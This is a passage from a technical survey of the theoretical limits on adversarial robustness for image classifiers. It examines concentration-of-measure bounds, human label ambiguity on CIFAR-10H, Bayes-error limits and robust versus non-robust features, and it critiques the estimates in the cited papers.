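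The limit equals 1 − h(α, ε). An attack on x can succeed exactly when some point of the error region E lies within ε of x, which means that x is in E(ε). The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore 1 − μ(E(ε)), which is at most 1 − h(α, ε) because E holds at least a share α of the inputs. To show that a classifier can reach this limit, take the region E whose expansion E(ε) is smallest among those holding at least a share α of the inputs. A classifier that gives a wrong label everywhere inside E and the true label everywhere outside it has robust accuracy 1 − μ(E(ε)), which equals the limit. This shows only that such a classifier exists. Building it would require knowing the true label of every possible input.

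Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that even a small error region is close to most inputs in any concentrated space. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and expanding any region that contains at least half of the inputs by a distance b covers at least 99.5% of them. If expanding the error region by b covered half of the inputs or fewer, the uncovered inputs would make up at least half. Expanding those by b would cover at least 99.5% of all inputs, including part of the error region. Some uncovered input would then lie within b of an error, which is a contradiction. So expanding the error region by b covers more than half of the inputs, and expanding it by b again covers at least 99.5%.

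Images with independent pixels would behave this way. If a model's error region holds a share s of the inputs, and each image has n pixels, then at most e^(−b²/n)/s of all inputs are more than b pixel changes away from an error. With a 1% error region, changing 85 of 784 pixels is enough to move 99% of images into it. With 100,000 pixels, the number is 960, which is less than 1% of the image. The proportion of pixels an attacker needs to change therefore falls as images get larger.

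### The Gaussian case

The concentration function has an exact formula when each of the n coordinates is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution and distance is Euclidean. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Then

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε)

The error region that expands least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. With α = 5%, the boundary is 1.645 from the centre. The errors and the inputs within distance 1 of them lie beyond 0.645 and make up 26% of all inputs. The share rises to 64% for distance 2 and 91% for distance 3. These shares are the minimum for any error region of the same size.

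These distances do not depend on n, but the length of a typical input is close to √n. For inputs with 784 coordinates, as in an MNIST digit, the typical length is 28. A perturbation of length 2 is about 7% of that, yet at least 64% of inputs are vulnerable to one. For inputs with 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of length 2 is under 4% of the typical length.

The result is much milder under the maximum norm, which most benchmarks use. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) showed that the same formula holds for this distribution when ε is the largest change to any one coordinate. The best half-space now depends on a single coordinate, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the other 783. At ε = 0.1 and an error of 5%, as few as 6.1% of inputs may be vulnerable. A change of 0.1 to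 every coordinate has a Euclidean length of 2.8, and a Euclidean budget of 2.8 would make at least 88% vulnerable. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) also reports that, for inputs in a cube, adversarial examples are harder to prove inevitable under the maximum norm.

### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a task they could analyse completely. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points only along the sphere, so that the true label could not change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere.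 For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem explains why such rare errors are so near. For a given error rate on the inner sphere, the error region that stays farthest from the other points is a round cap. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface is close to the equator, and a 1% cap starts at a height of only 0.10. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about z/√n, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. This is 0.10 for a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, and doubling it requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000.

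Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, and all were nearly as robust as is theoretically possible for their error rates. Their errors are therefore enough to explain their vulnerability on this task. The errors can be avoided, however. A simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when it had unlimited data, and it had no adversarial examples.

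The theorem assumes Euclidean distance and points spread evenly over the sphere, so that no direction differs from any other. Images are not spread evenly. MNIST digits, for example, vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most. Gilmer and colleagues found a half-space along one of the directions of greatest variation that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows about five times the distance that this network achieved with a similar number of errors. In a direction with little variation, a half-space containing only 0.01% of the digits was at an average distance of 0.084, so the position of the errors can matter far more than their number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph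 on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry and not as a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

### Measuring concentration in real images

The concentration function for photographs can't be computed exactly, because nobody knows their true distribution or can search every possible error region. In 2019 Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated it by counting images in a dataset and searching only regions of a simple kind. For the maximum norm, each region was the space outside a set of boxes. Their algorithm finds the images with the closest neighbours, groups them into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. It adjusts the boxes until the space outside them contains the required share of training images, and then counts how many new images lie within ε of that space. The researchers proved that the estimate approaches the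 true concentration function if the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

A search with a limited number of boxes may miss a better region. Apart from sampling error, the count is therefore an upper bound on h, and one minus the count is a lower bound on the intrinsic robustness limit.

Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with half-spaces. The distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula, which also gives the robust radius of a linear classifier. Their algorithm tries boundaries at right angles to the directions in which the images vary most. They checked both methods on artificial Gaussian data with 784 coordinates, an error of 5% and ε = 1, where the right answer is 25.95%. The half-space method gave 26.37%, while the box method gave 89.75%. The half-spaces also expanded far less than the boxes on images. The table gives the percentage of test images within ε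 of the best region each method found.

| Dataset and minimum error | ε (maximum norm) | Boxes, 2019 | Half-spaces, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1% | 0.1 | 3.64 | 1.35 |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.3 | 7.24 | 1.75 |
| MNIST, 1% | 0.4 | 9.92 | 1.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 2/255 | 8.13 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 8/255 | 18.13 | 6.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 16/255 | 28.83 | 7.34 |

A half-space based on average brightness shows how the percentages can be so low. Suppose a classifier is wrong about only the darkest 5% of pictures. An allowed perturbation can lower a picture's average brightness by at most 8/255, which it does by darkening every pixel by that amount. The attacker can therefore succeed only on pictures whose average brightness is within 8/255 above the threshold.

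At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the half-space estimate gives an intrinsic robustness limit of at least 93.7%. A classifier with a 5% error cannot exceed 95% accuracy even without an attacker, so concentration accounts for little more than one percentage point of lost accuracy. The 2019 estimate by Mahloujifar and colleagues was less favourable. They matched the error of a well-known adversarially trained network and found a region that left 29% of images vulnerable, compared with 53% for the network. They concluded that concentration was not the only cause of the vulnerability. Prescott and colleagues concluded that it was not an important cause on these benchmarks.

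That stronger conclusion is sound as a claim about the distribution of the images. But the classifier behind the 93.7% is hypothetical, and it may be impossible to learn from a finite set of labelled images. The estimate also ignores the labels, and including them lowers the bound.

### Estimates from image generators

Other researchers have studied the limit using generators, which are programs that turn a list of random normal numbers z into a picture. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived upper bounds on the robustness of every classifier when the generator is smooth, meaning that small changes to z make only small changes to the picture.

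The bound comes from applying the Gaussian formula to z. Suppose that moving z by a distance r changes the picture by at most L·r. An attacker can then move z by ε/L while changing the picture by at most ε, so if the error rate is α, the share of vulnerable pictures is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L). With an error rate of 5% and ε equal to L, at least 26% of pictures are vulnerable. A smoother generator has a smaller L, which tightens the limit on robustness.

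*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) estimated L at 27 for a generator trained on all the MNIST digits together. The bound of Fawzi and colleagues then exceeded 100% for Euclidean budgets up to 3, so it set no meaningful limit. Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to generators that produce each class separately, which are smoother because pictures within a class differ less. L ranged from 9.4 to 14.9 for ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32 pixels square. With an error of 15% and ε = 3, the formula gives a limit of about 80%, while the best network they trained reached 28%. For generated digits, the limit was 97.2% with an error of 1.5%.

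These limits are probably looser still, because Zhang and colleagues estimated L by sampling points near each z. Sampling tends to miss the largest change, and a larger L would raise the limit. The bounds also describe generated pictures, which may vary less than real ones. In *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019) extracted explicit probability densities from generators. An upper bound on the density can also bound concentration, but they found the densities of natural images hard to interpret.

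Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack restricted to pictures the generator could produce. The trained networks resisted this attack much better than an unrestricted one and came closer to the theoretical limit. Most of the successful perturbations therefore created pictures that the generator cannot produce, and the Gaussian argument does not apply to those pictures.

### What happens at higher resolution

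MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and concentration should matter more as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square, which takes a colour picture from 12,288 values at the smallest size to 480,000 at the largest. Their three datasets cover 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), 30 kinds of food (Food-30), and pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator (ResynthDB).

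For each dataset and resolution, they trained 16 networks, one for each combination of four architectures with either standard training or one of three defences, including adversarial training. They attacked each network with a form of PGD that stops as soon as the label changes, and recorded the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value. The table shows the MSE needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The last two columns give the equivalent Euclidean length, the square root of the product of the MSE and the number of colour values.

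| Dataset | MSE at 64 pixels (millionths) | MSE at 400 pixels (millionths) | Length at 64 pixels | Length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 56.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE required for an adversarial example fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises. This is true of the change per pixel, which matters most for whether people notice the perturbation, but the perturbation's Euclidean length increased on all three datasets. In the Gaussian case the length stays constant, so the theory predicts that the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. The MSE for the real networks also fell, but by less.

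Geometry does not make even this smaller fall unavoidable. A network for larger pictures could average each block of pixels down to a single pixel, then apply the best network for 64-pixel pictures. To fool it, an attacker would have to shift the block averages by as much as before. The smallest change that does this shifts every pixel in a block equally, so the MSE is the same as for the 64-pixel pictures. The fall must therefore come from how networks trained on larger pictures use those pictures. Perhaps these networks rely on fine detail that block averaging would remove.

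Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked whether real images satisfy the assumptions of the impossibility theorems. They used the cube theorem from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, which covers even a perfect classifier because it counts any change of answer as a success. Suppose a class has a density of at most U times that of inputs spread evenly over the cube, and the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then the share of the class that is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a different answer is at least

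1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

With U = 10 and ε = 1, the formula gives 93%. Two random points in a cube with 3,072 dimensions are about 23 apart, so a distance of 1 is small by comparison. But the result depends on U being modest. If a class occupies a tiny part of the cube, its density there, and therefore U, must be very large, and the formula gives a negative number.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the classes occupy tiny volumes, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that always gives the same answer. A protected input has to lie at least ε inside the region where the classifier gives the right label, and in high dimensions very little of a region's volume is that far from its boundary. In a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, the points at least 0.01 below the surface fill about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴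 of the volume. Small volumes alone don't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same volume. But if the classes also lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each class the region around its own inputs is robust. Pal and colleagues call such distributions "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure has nearly the opposite effect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localised".

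To measure localisation, they drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the pictures vary. The geometric mean of the side lengths for a VegSeed class was about 0.45 at 32 pixels and about 0.05 at 96 pixels. Raising 0.05 to the power of 27,648, the number of dimensions at 96 pixels, gives an extremely small volume. At 32 pixels, the cube theorem gives a result only if the MSE exceeds about 0.25, which is enough to turn a black-and-white picture entirely grey, whereas the attacks in the table needed an MSE of less than 0.001.

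The boxes may be too small, because the researchers expanded the 300 original pictures in each VegSeed class to at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them, and such copies vary less than new photographs would. But the gap between 0.25 and 0.001 is large enough that the conclusion would hold even with a considerable error. A box around the whole VegSeed dataset was also very thin, with an average side of about 0.10 at 96 pixels, so much of the localisation is common to all the pictures and doesn't separate the classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that measuring the separation directly is intractable for real images.

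The impossibility theorems therefore do not apply to these pictures, even though networks become more vulnerable per pixel as the pictures grow. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data distribution or the network architecture. Architecture can be enough to cause vulnerability in some cases. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the same kind of geometry to show that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

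### From shares to single images

A concentration bound limits how many images can be robust for a classifier, but does not identify which ones. In the Gaussian case with a 5% error, one classifier might be wrong when the first coordinate is above 1.645, and another when it is below −1.645. At a Euclidean budget of 1, each is robust on 74% of inputs. An input with a first coordinate of 1.5 is only 0.145 from an error of the first classifier, but more than 3 from any error of the second. On the sphere, where all points are alike, a rotation can bring the error region to any point, so the geometry alone does not make one input more robust than another.

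Under the bound, universally robust images can also be rare even when every classifier is as robust as possible. Each of the two classifiers above is robust on 74% of inputs, but only 48% of inputs are robust for both. Adding two more classifiers that err at the extremes of the second coordinate, each also robust on 74% of inputs, reduces the share that is robust for all four to 23%.

The box method of Mahloujifar and colleagues suggests one way in which real images might differ in robustness. Its error region avoids the dense clusters, so images with many close neighbours would be the safest for a classifier with that region. But nobody has trained such a classifier, and a trained network's errors need not fall in the same region. In the Flickr search, photographs that had survived attacks on three networks were far more likely than random ones to survive attacks on a fourth. The networks'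 errors must therefore lie in similar places relative to the photographs. The concentration function cannot explain this similarity, because it applies to each error region separately.

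## The view that ambiguous labels set the limit

The argument from concentration of measure applies to all images alike, but people find some images much harder to name than others. Many CIFAR-10 pictures are small and blurred, and a few could be either a cat or a dog. No classifier can be reliably right about such a picture, because the "correct" label depends on who assigned it. Ambiguity also affects a clear picture of a cat if it lies within ε of one that half of people call a cat and half a dog. An attacker can turn the first picture into the second, and half of people will then reject whatever answer the classifier gives.

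If a picture is clear and far from every other class, a classifier could correctly label every point in the ball around it. On this view, these are the intrinsically robust pictures, while ambiguous pictures and their near neighbours cannot be made robust.

### Measuring ambiguity

Measuring ambiguity requires many people to label each image. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort 200 images each from the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set into its ten classes, as quickly and accurately as possible. They included an obvious image every 20 trials to check attention, and discarded the answers of 14 people who did badly on these. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each test image. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people disagree more about low-resolution images.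 Some of the measured ambiguity therefore comes from the 32-pixel format and would disappear in a sharper photograph of the same object.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, turned these votes into a score for each image:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

The score ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows the calculation for four images with the assigned label "cat", each judged by 50 people.

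| Image | Votes | Calculation | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 50 cat | 1 − 1 + 0 | 0 |
| Nearly clear | 48 cat, 2 dog | 1 − 0.96 + 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Ambiguous | 25 cat, 25 dog | 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 |
| Mislabelled | 2 cat, 48 dog | 1 − 0.04 + 0.96 | 1.92 |

A score above 1 means that some other label got more votes than the assigned one. High scores can therefore reflect either an ambiguous image or a wrong label. Nearly everyone sees a dog in the last picture in the table, so that picture is not ambiguous. A classifier could robustly call it a dog, but the benchmark would count that answer as an error.

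More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images score below 0.1, which allows about two dissenting votes in 50. About 2% score above 0.7, the score for a 65–35 split between two labels. Zhang and Evans also write that about 400 images score above 1.2, but this can't be right if only 2% of the 10,000 images (about 200) score above 0.7.

### Where the errors lie

Zhang and Evans used the scores to correct the limit derived from concentration, which does not account for where a trained classifier would make its errors. They illustrated the problem with two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with different centres, and whose true label changes halfway between them. They proved that the error region that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one class, as far as possible from the other.

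Suppose the inputs are single numbers, with one class centred at −2, the other at 2, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If a classifier must err on 5% of inputs, the fewest inputs are vulnerable when its errors are everything above 3.28. An attacker who can move an input by up to 1 can reach that region from any point above 2.28, which makes 19.5% of inputs vulnerable. But a classifier is unlikely to make its errors there, because inputs above 3.28 are among the easiest to classify, with neighbours that all belong to the same class. A more realistic classifier with a 5% error would switch labels slightly too late, at 0.74 instead of 0. The attacker can reach its errors, which lie between 0 and 0.74, from anywhere between −1 and 1.74. This makes 27.7% of inputs vulnerable, so its robust accuracy is 72.3%, compared with 80.5% for the classifier that errs above 3.28.

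If real classifiers err where classes meet, the images they get wrong should be more ambiguous than average. Zhang and Evans checked this on networks of several designs, at many stages of standard and adversarial training. As a network became more accurate, the average label uncertainty of the images it still misclassified rose. For the leading robust models on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, average label uncertainty was between 0.17 and 0.23 for misclassified images and below 0.1 for all test images.

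These averages confirm the prediction, but they are low. An image scores 0.17 if 8.5% of people choose the same wrong label and everyone else chooses the assigned one. Since no score is negative, an average of 0.23 means that at most 23% of the misclassified images score 1 or more. For at least three-quarters of these models' errors, people therefore chose the assigned label more often than any other.

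### A lower limit on robust accuracy

Zhang and Evans then repeated the search for the error region that expands least, but accepted only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. They ran the search on half of the CIFAR-10 test images and measured the result on the other half. For classifiers with an ordinary error of at least 8%, the estimated limit at 8/255 fell from about 90% to about 82%.

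The best adversarially trained model at the time was about 92% accurate on unperturbed images and 66% accurate under attack, so attacks lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points. Concentration accounts for about two of these points and the label requirement for another eight, which leaves 16 unexplained.

The label requirement has much less effect at a lower error rate. The table gives the estimated limits (%) for classifiers with about 5% error.

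| Norm | Budget | Without labels | Label uncertainty at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4/255 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| Maximum | 8/255 | 92.4 | 91.0 |
| Maximum | 16/255 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Euclidean | 0.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Euclidean | 1.0 | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Euclidean | 1.5 | 91.8 | 82.9 |

At 8/255 the requirement lowers the limit by only 1.4 points, and the second estimate had a standard deviation of 1.0 over five runs. The effect is clearer at larger budgets. So the drop from 90% to 82% depends heavily on the assumed error rate, and a more accurate classifier would have a considerably higher limit.

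Even for less accurate classifiers, the true limit may be above 82%. The search places a small number of boxes one at a time (ten at 8/255 in the runs with 5% error), and a better search could find a region that expands less. Prescott and colleagues found such regions when they replaced boxes with half-spaces.

The limit also applies only to classifiers whose errors fall on images as ambiguous as those that existing models get wrong. The figure of 0.17 describes current classifiers, and the theory doesn't require future ones to match it. Zhang and Evans also judge attacks by the true label of the perturbed image, so no attack would succeed against a classifier that placed the boundary between two classes exactly right, however many images lay near it. Their result therefore supports the claim that errors are concentrated among ambiguous images, but doesn't show that those images can't be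 protected.

### Declining to answer

If ambiguity causes many failures, a classifier should do much better when it can decline ambiguous images. Zhang and Evans tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by removing the 2% of test images with label uncertainty above 0.7. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, and ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3%.

Removing 2% of the images could not have raised robust accuracy above 60.7%, even if the model had failed on every one of them. Zhang and Evans consider it promising that the actual result, 60.4%, came close to this maximum. The result does show that the score identifies fragile images well. The model was robust on 5,950 of the 10,000 images before the removal and on about 5,920 of the 9,800 that remained. It had therefore failed on roughly 170 of the 200 removed images, or 85%, compared with 40.5% of the whole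 test set.

But those 170 images make up only about 4% of the model's 4,050 failures. Most people label the other 96% the same way the benchmark does. Ambiguity in the original image strongly predicts failure, but it is too rare to account for most failures.

In a small labelling test by Bartoldson and colleagues, also at 8/255, roughly 28% of the perturbed images that had fooled their best model no longer fitted their labels. The two results concern different models, but together they suggest that more failures come from clear images that become ambiguous when perturbed than from images that were ambiguous to begin with.

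The abstention test also used about 50 human opinions of each image, which a deployed classifier would not have. Networks are a poor substitute for these opinions. Zhang and Evans tried confident learning, which uses a trained network's probabilities to flag likely labelling errors, but more than 30% of the flagged images had a label uncertainty of 0, and fewer than a quarter had one above 0.5.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) found a similar mismatch in eight networks from three families. The rank correlation between a network's uncertainty and human disagreement on CIFAR-10H was only 0.24 to 0.35. All eight networks gave the same answer for 93% of the images that people agreed on, but also for 78% of the images that people disagreed on. A classifier that declined to answer whenever the networks disagreed would therefore still label most of the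 images that people disagreed on.

The networks in that study had no robustness training, but robust classifiers also match human judgement imperfectly. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between two labels for the pictures. The classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, but less well than the majority opinion of other people did. Ambiguity to people therefore doesn't fully explain why robust classifiers disagree. The pictures were designed to cause disagreement, so they can't show how often it occurs on ordinary photographs.

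### Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, took a more direct route from ambiguity to a limit. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could have on a task. If a certain picture shows a cat in 70% of cases and a dog in 30%, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error averages this over all inputs:

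Bayes error = average of (1 − probability of the most likely label)

A robust classifier must extend each image's label to the whole ball of radius ε around it. Zhang and Sun model this as blurring the classes by spreading each image's label evenly over its ball, so a point within ε of both a cat and a dog receives some of each label. They proved that blurring cannot lower the Bayes error, because a classifier can choose the best label for each original image separately but must choose a single label for everything that has spread to the same point. Blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, two artificial datasets with two-dimensional inputs.

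The Bayes error on the blurred data limits robust accuracy. A classifier that is right everywhere in a ball is also right at a random point in it, so its robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on the blurred data.

This limit is valid but can be loose. Suppose images are single numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1, with cats below 0.5 and dogs above. The Bayes error is zero. With ε = 0.1, blurring mixes the labels between 0.4 and 0.6, which raises the Bayes error to 5%. The actual loss is 20%, because benchmarks require a classifier to give the original label throughout the ball around an image. The balls around a robust cat and a robust dog therefore cannot overlap, so the two images must be at least 0.2 apart, and any classifier must fail on a stretch of images 0.2 long. Under Zhang and Evans's test, a classifier that switches from cat to dog at 0.5 would lose nothing.

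### Counting every uncertain image as lost

Zhang and Sun tightened the limit by requiring a classifier to agree with every label that can occur anywhere in the ball. If an image's label is "cat" 99% of the time and "dog" 1% of the time, any answer is sometimes wrong, so the whole image counts as lost. The share of images lost is therefore at least the share with any label uncertainty. For a task with K classes, the share lost is also at least K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error, because the best guess about an uncertain image is right at least one time in K. With ten classes, a Bayes error of 5% implies a loss of at least 5.6%.

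This condition is too strict to be useful when classes overlap a little everywhere, as they do in Moons. A network trained on Moons had a certified accuracy of 84.24% by the usual test, but practically zero by the strict test, which also checked the labels of sampled neighbours. A classifier that has a 99% chance of being right about each neighbour has less than a 1% chance of making no mistakes on 500 of them. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that such large reductions may call for a different definition of robustness.

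Human votes give an equally implausible result. Zhang and Sun cite CIFAR-10H as evidence that over a third of CIFAR-10 images have uncertain labels. Singh and Pakrashi report a higher count, with annotators unanimous on only 3,565 of the 10,000 test images. If a single dissenting vote made an image impossible to protect, no classifier could exceed 35.65% accuracy, even with a perturbation budget of zero. But many dissenting votes may be accidental. If people clicked the wrong label 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images would receive at least one wrong vote out of 51. Ordinary classifiers also label most of the disputed images correctly. Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks agreed with one another on 5,044 of the 6,435 disputed images, and were wrong about only eight of those.

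### The 67.49% bound for CIFAR-10

Zhang and Sun's main numerical result is that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. They offer this limit as an explanation for slow progress in certified training, which raised the best certified accuracy only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

In their experiments, the bound applies to a budget of 2/255 under the maximum norm, although their introduction discusses accuracy losses at 8/255. The bound falls as the budget grows, so the same method would give a lower figure at 8/255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' best model reached a robust accuracy of 73.7% at 8/255. That figure comes from an attack, not a proof, but it suggests that the bound is too low.

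One possible reason is the way Zhang and Sun estimated how the classes are distributed. The calculation requires the probability density of each class at every point, which nobody knows for photographs, so they used kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth bump on each known image and adds the bumps together. CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes appear to overlap.

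Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are a Euclidean distance of 10 apart, and a Gaussian of the same width is centered on each. The estimated probability that the cat picture shows a dog is less than one in 100,000 if the width is 2, 12% if it is 5, and 38% if it is 10. Zhang and Sun do not report the width they used for CIFAR-10 or how the bound changes with it.

CIFAR-10 itself provides no evidence that its classes overlap. Zhang and Sun prove in an appendix that the Bayes error is above zero only if identical inputs can have different labels, and CIFAR-10 assigns one label to each image. Any overlap in the calculation must therefore come from additional human labels or from the density estimate.

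Another problem is that the formula for the 67.49% bound still applies an all-or-nothing rule near the borders between classes. The bound relaxes the strict condition because benchmarks check only the original image's label. Away from the borders, the formula therefore counts an uncertain image as lost only in proportion to the probability of its less likely labels. But after blurring the classes, it gives each point its most likely label and counts every point within ε of a change of label as completely lost.

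This rule can give a positive loss even when no loss is necessary. Suppose cats are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and dogs from 0.6 to 1, with ε = 0.1. A classifier that switches at 0.5 protects practically every image, so the unavoidable loss is zero. Blurring spreads the cats up to 0.5 and the dogs down to 0.5. The formula then counts all the blurred data between 0.4 and 0.6 as lost, which is 6.25% of the total, even though no original images lie strictly between those points. It wrongly counts blurred copies as images that need their own protection. Even with perfect density estimates, the formula does not always give a true upper bound.

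The bound is also a poor measure of how much people disagree about labels. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, between 3.1% and 5.2%. Their robustness formula gave estimated losses of 25.0% to 32.7%, at least six times as large. Most of the loss therefore comes from how close the estimated classes are to one another, and only a small part from uncertainty about the original images.

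### Allowing a few perturbations to succeed

The limit is much higher under a weaker definition of robustness. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, call an image probabilistically robust if the classifier labels it correctly and gives a different answer for at most a fraction κ of the points in the ball around it. They proved that the best classifier under this definition gives each image the most common answer in its ball. Following this rule, they took a vote among 100 random neighbours of each image, which improved every network they tested by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

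With κ = 0.1 and the same budgets as before, the bounds for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were over 27% higher than those for full robustness, and close to the bounds on ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best training method reached 90.6%, within about 0.2% of the bound.

The bound is so high because probabilistic robustness guarantees very little protection against a deliberate attack. Zhang and Sun proved that, for the best classifier, each image that passes the test is fully robust in a smaller box of size

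ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

where n is the number of dimensions. With κ = 0.1 and n = 2, the smaller box is 55% of the original size. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.05%. At a budget of 2/255, that is roughly a thousandth of one colour step. An attacker can choose any point outside that small box, including the few that the classifier gets wrong.

Uncertainty about the original images lowers both bounds, because a classifier has to label the original image correctly under either definition. This uncertainty therefore can't explain most of the gap between 67.49% and roughly 91% on CIFAR-10. That gap comes mainly from images near a border between the estimated classes, where nearly all perturbations are harmless but an attacker can still find one that works.

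## The view that robustness depends on the features an image carries

Ambiguity doesn't explain most failures, because attacks usually succeed on pictures that people name easily. Another explanation is that robustness depends on the patterns a network uses to recognise a picture. Some, such as the outline of a ship, survive small changes to the pixels. Others are faint regularities that people don't notice, and a small perturbation can erase or reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image datasets contain many of these faint patterns, and that ordinary networks learn them because they help to predict labels. On this view, an image resists attack when its sturdier patterns are enough to determine its label.

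### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues defined a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is at least some ρ > 0, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- A useful feature is robust if the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ), over all allowed perturbations δ, is at least some γ > 0.
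- A useful feature is non-robust if that second average is negative, so that an attacker can make the feature point to the wrong label.

For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, both normally distributed within each class. The first, x1, has mean y and a standard deviation of 1. The second, x2, has mean 0.2y and a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.3. After scaling, the average of y·f is 0.71 for x1, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.49, so x1 is robust. For x2 the average is 0.89, but the attacker can lower it to −0.45, so x2 is non-robust.

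The sign of the non-robust number, x2, predicts the label correctly for 97.7% of inputs, compared with 84.1% for the sign of x1. The most accurate classifier without an attack uses the sign of x1 + 20·x2 and is right 98.7% of the time. Under attack, its accuracy falls to 33%, while a classifier that uses x1 alone is right 76% of the time. Standard training optimises only for accuracy without an attack, so it favours the less robust classifier.

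Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in Gaussian tasks like this one, adversarial training with a small budget treats every feature as noisier than it is. It replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

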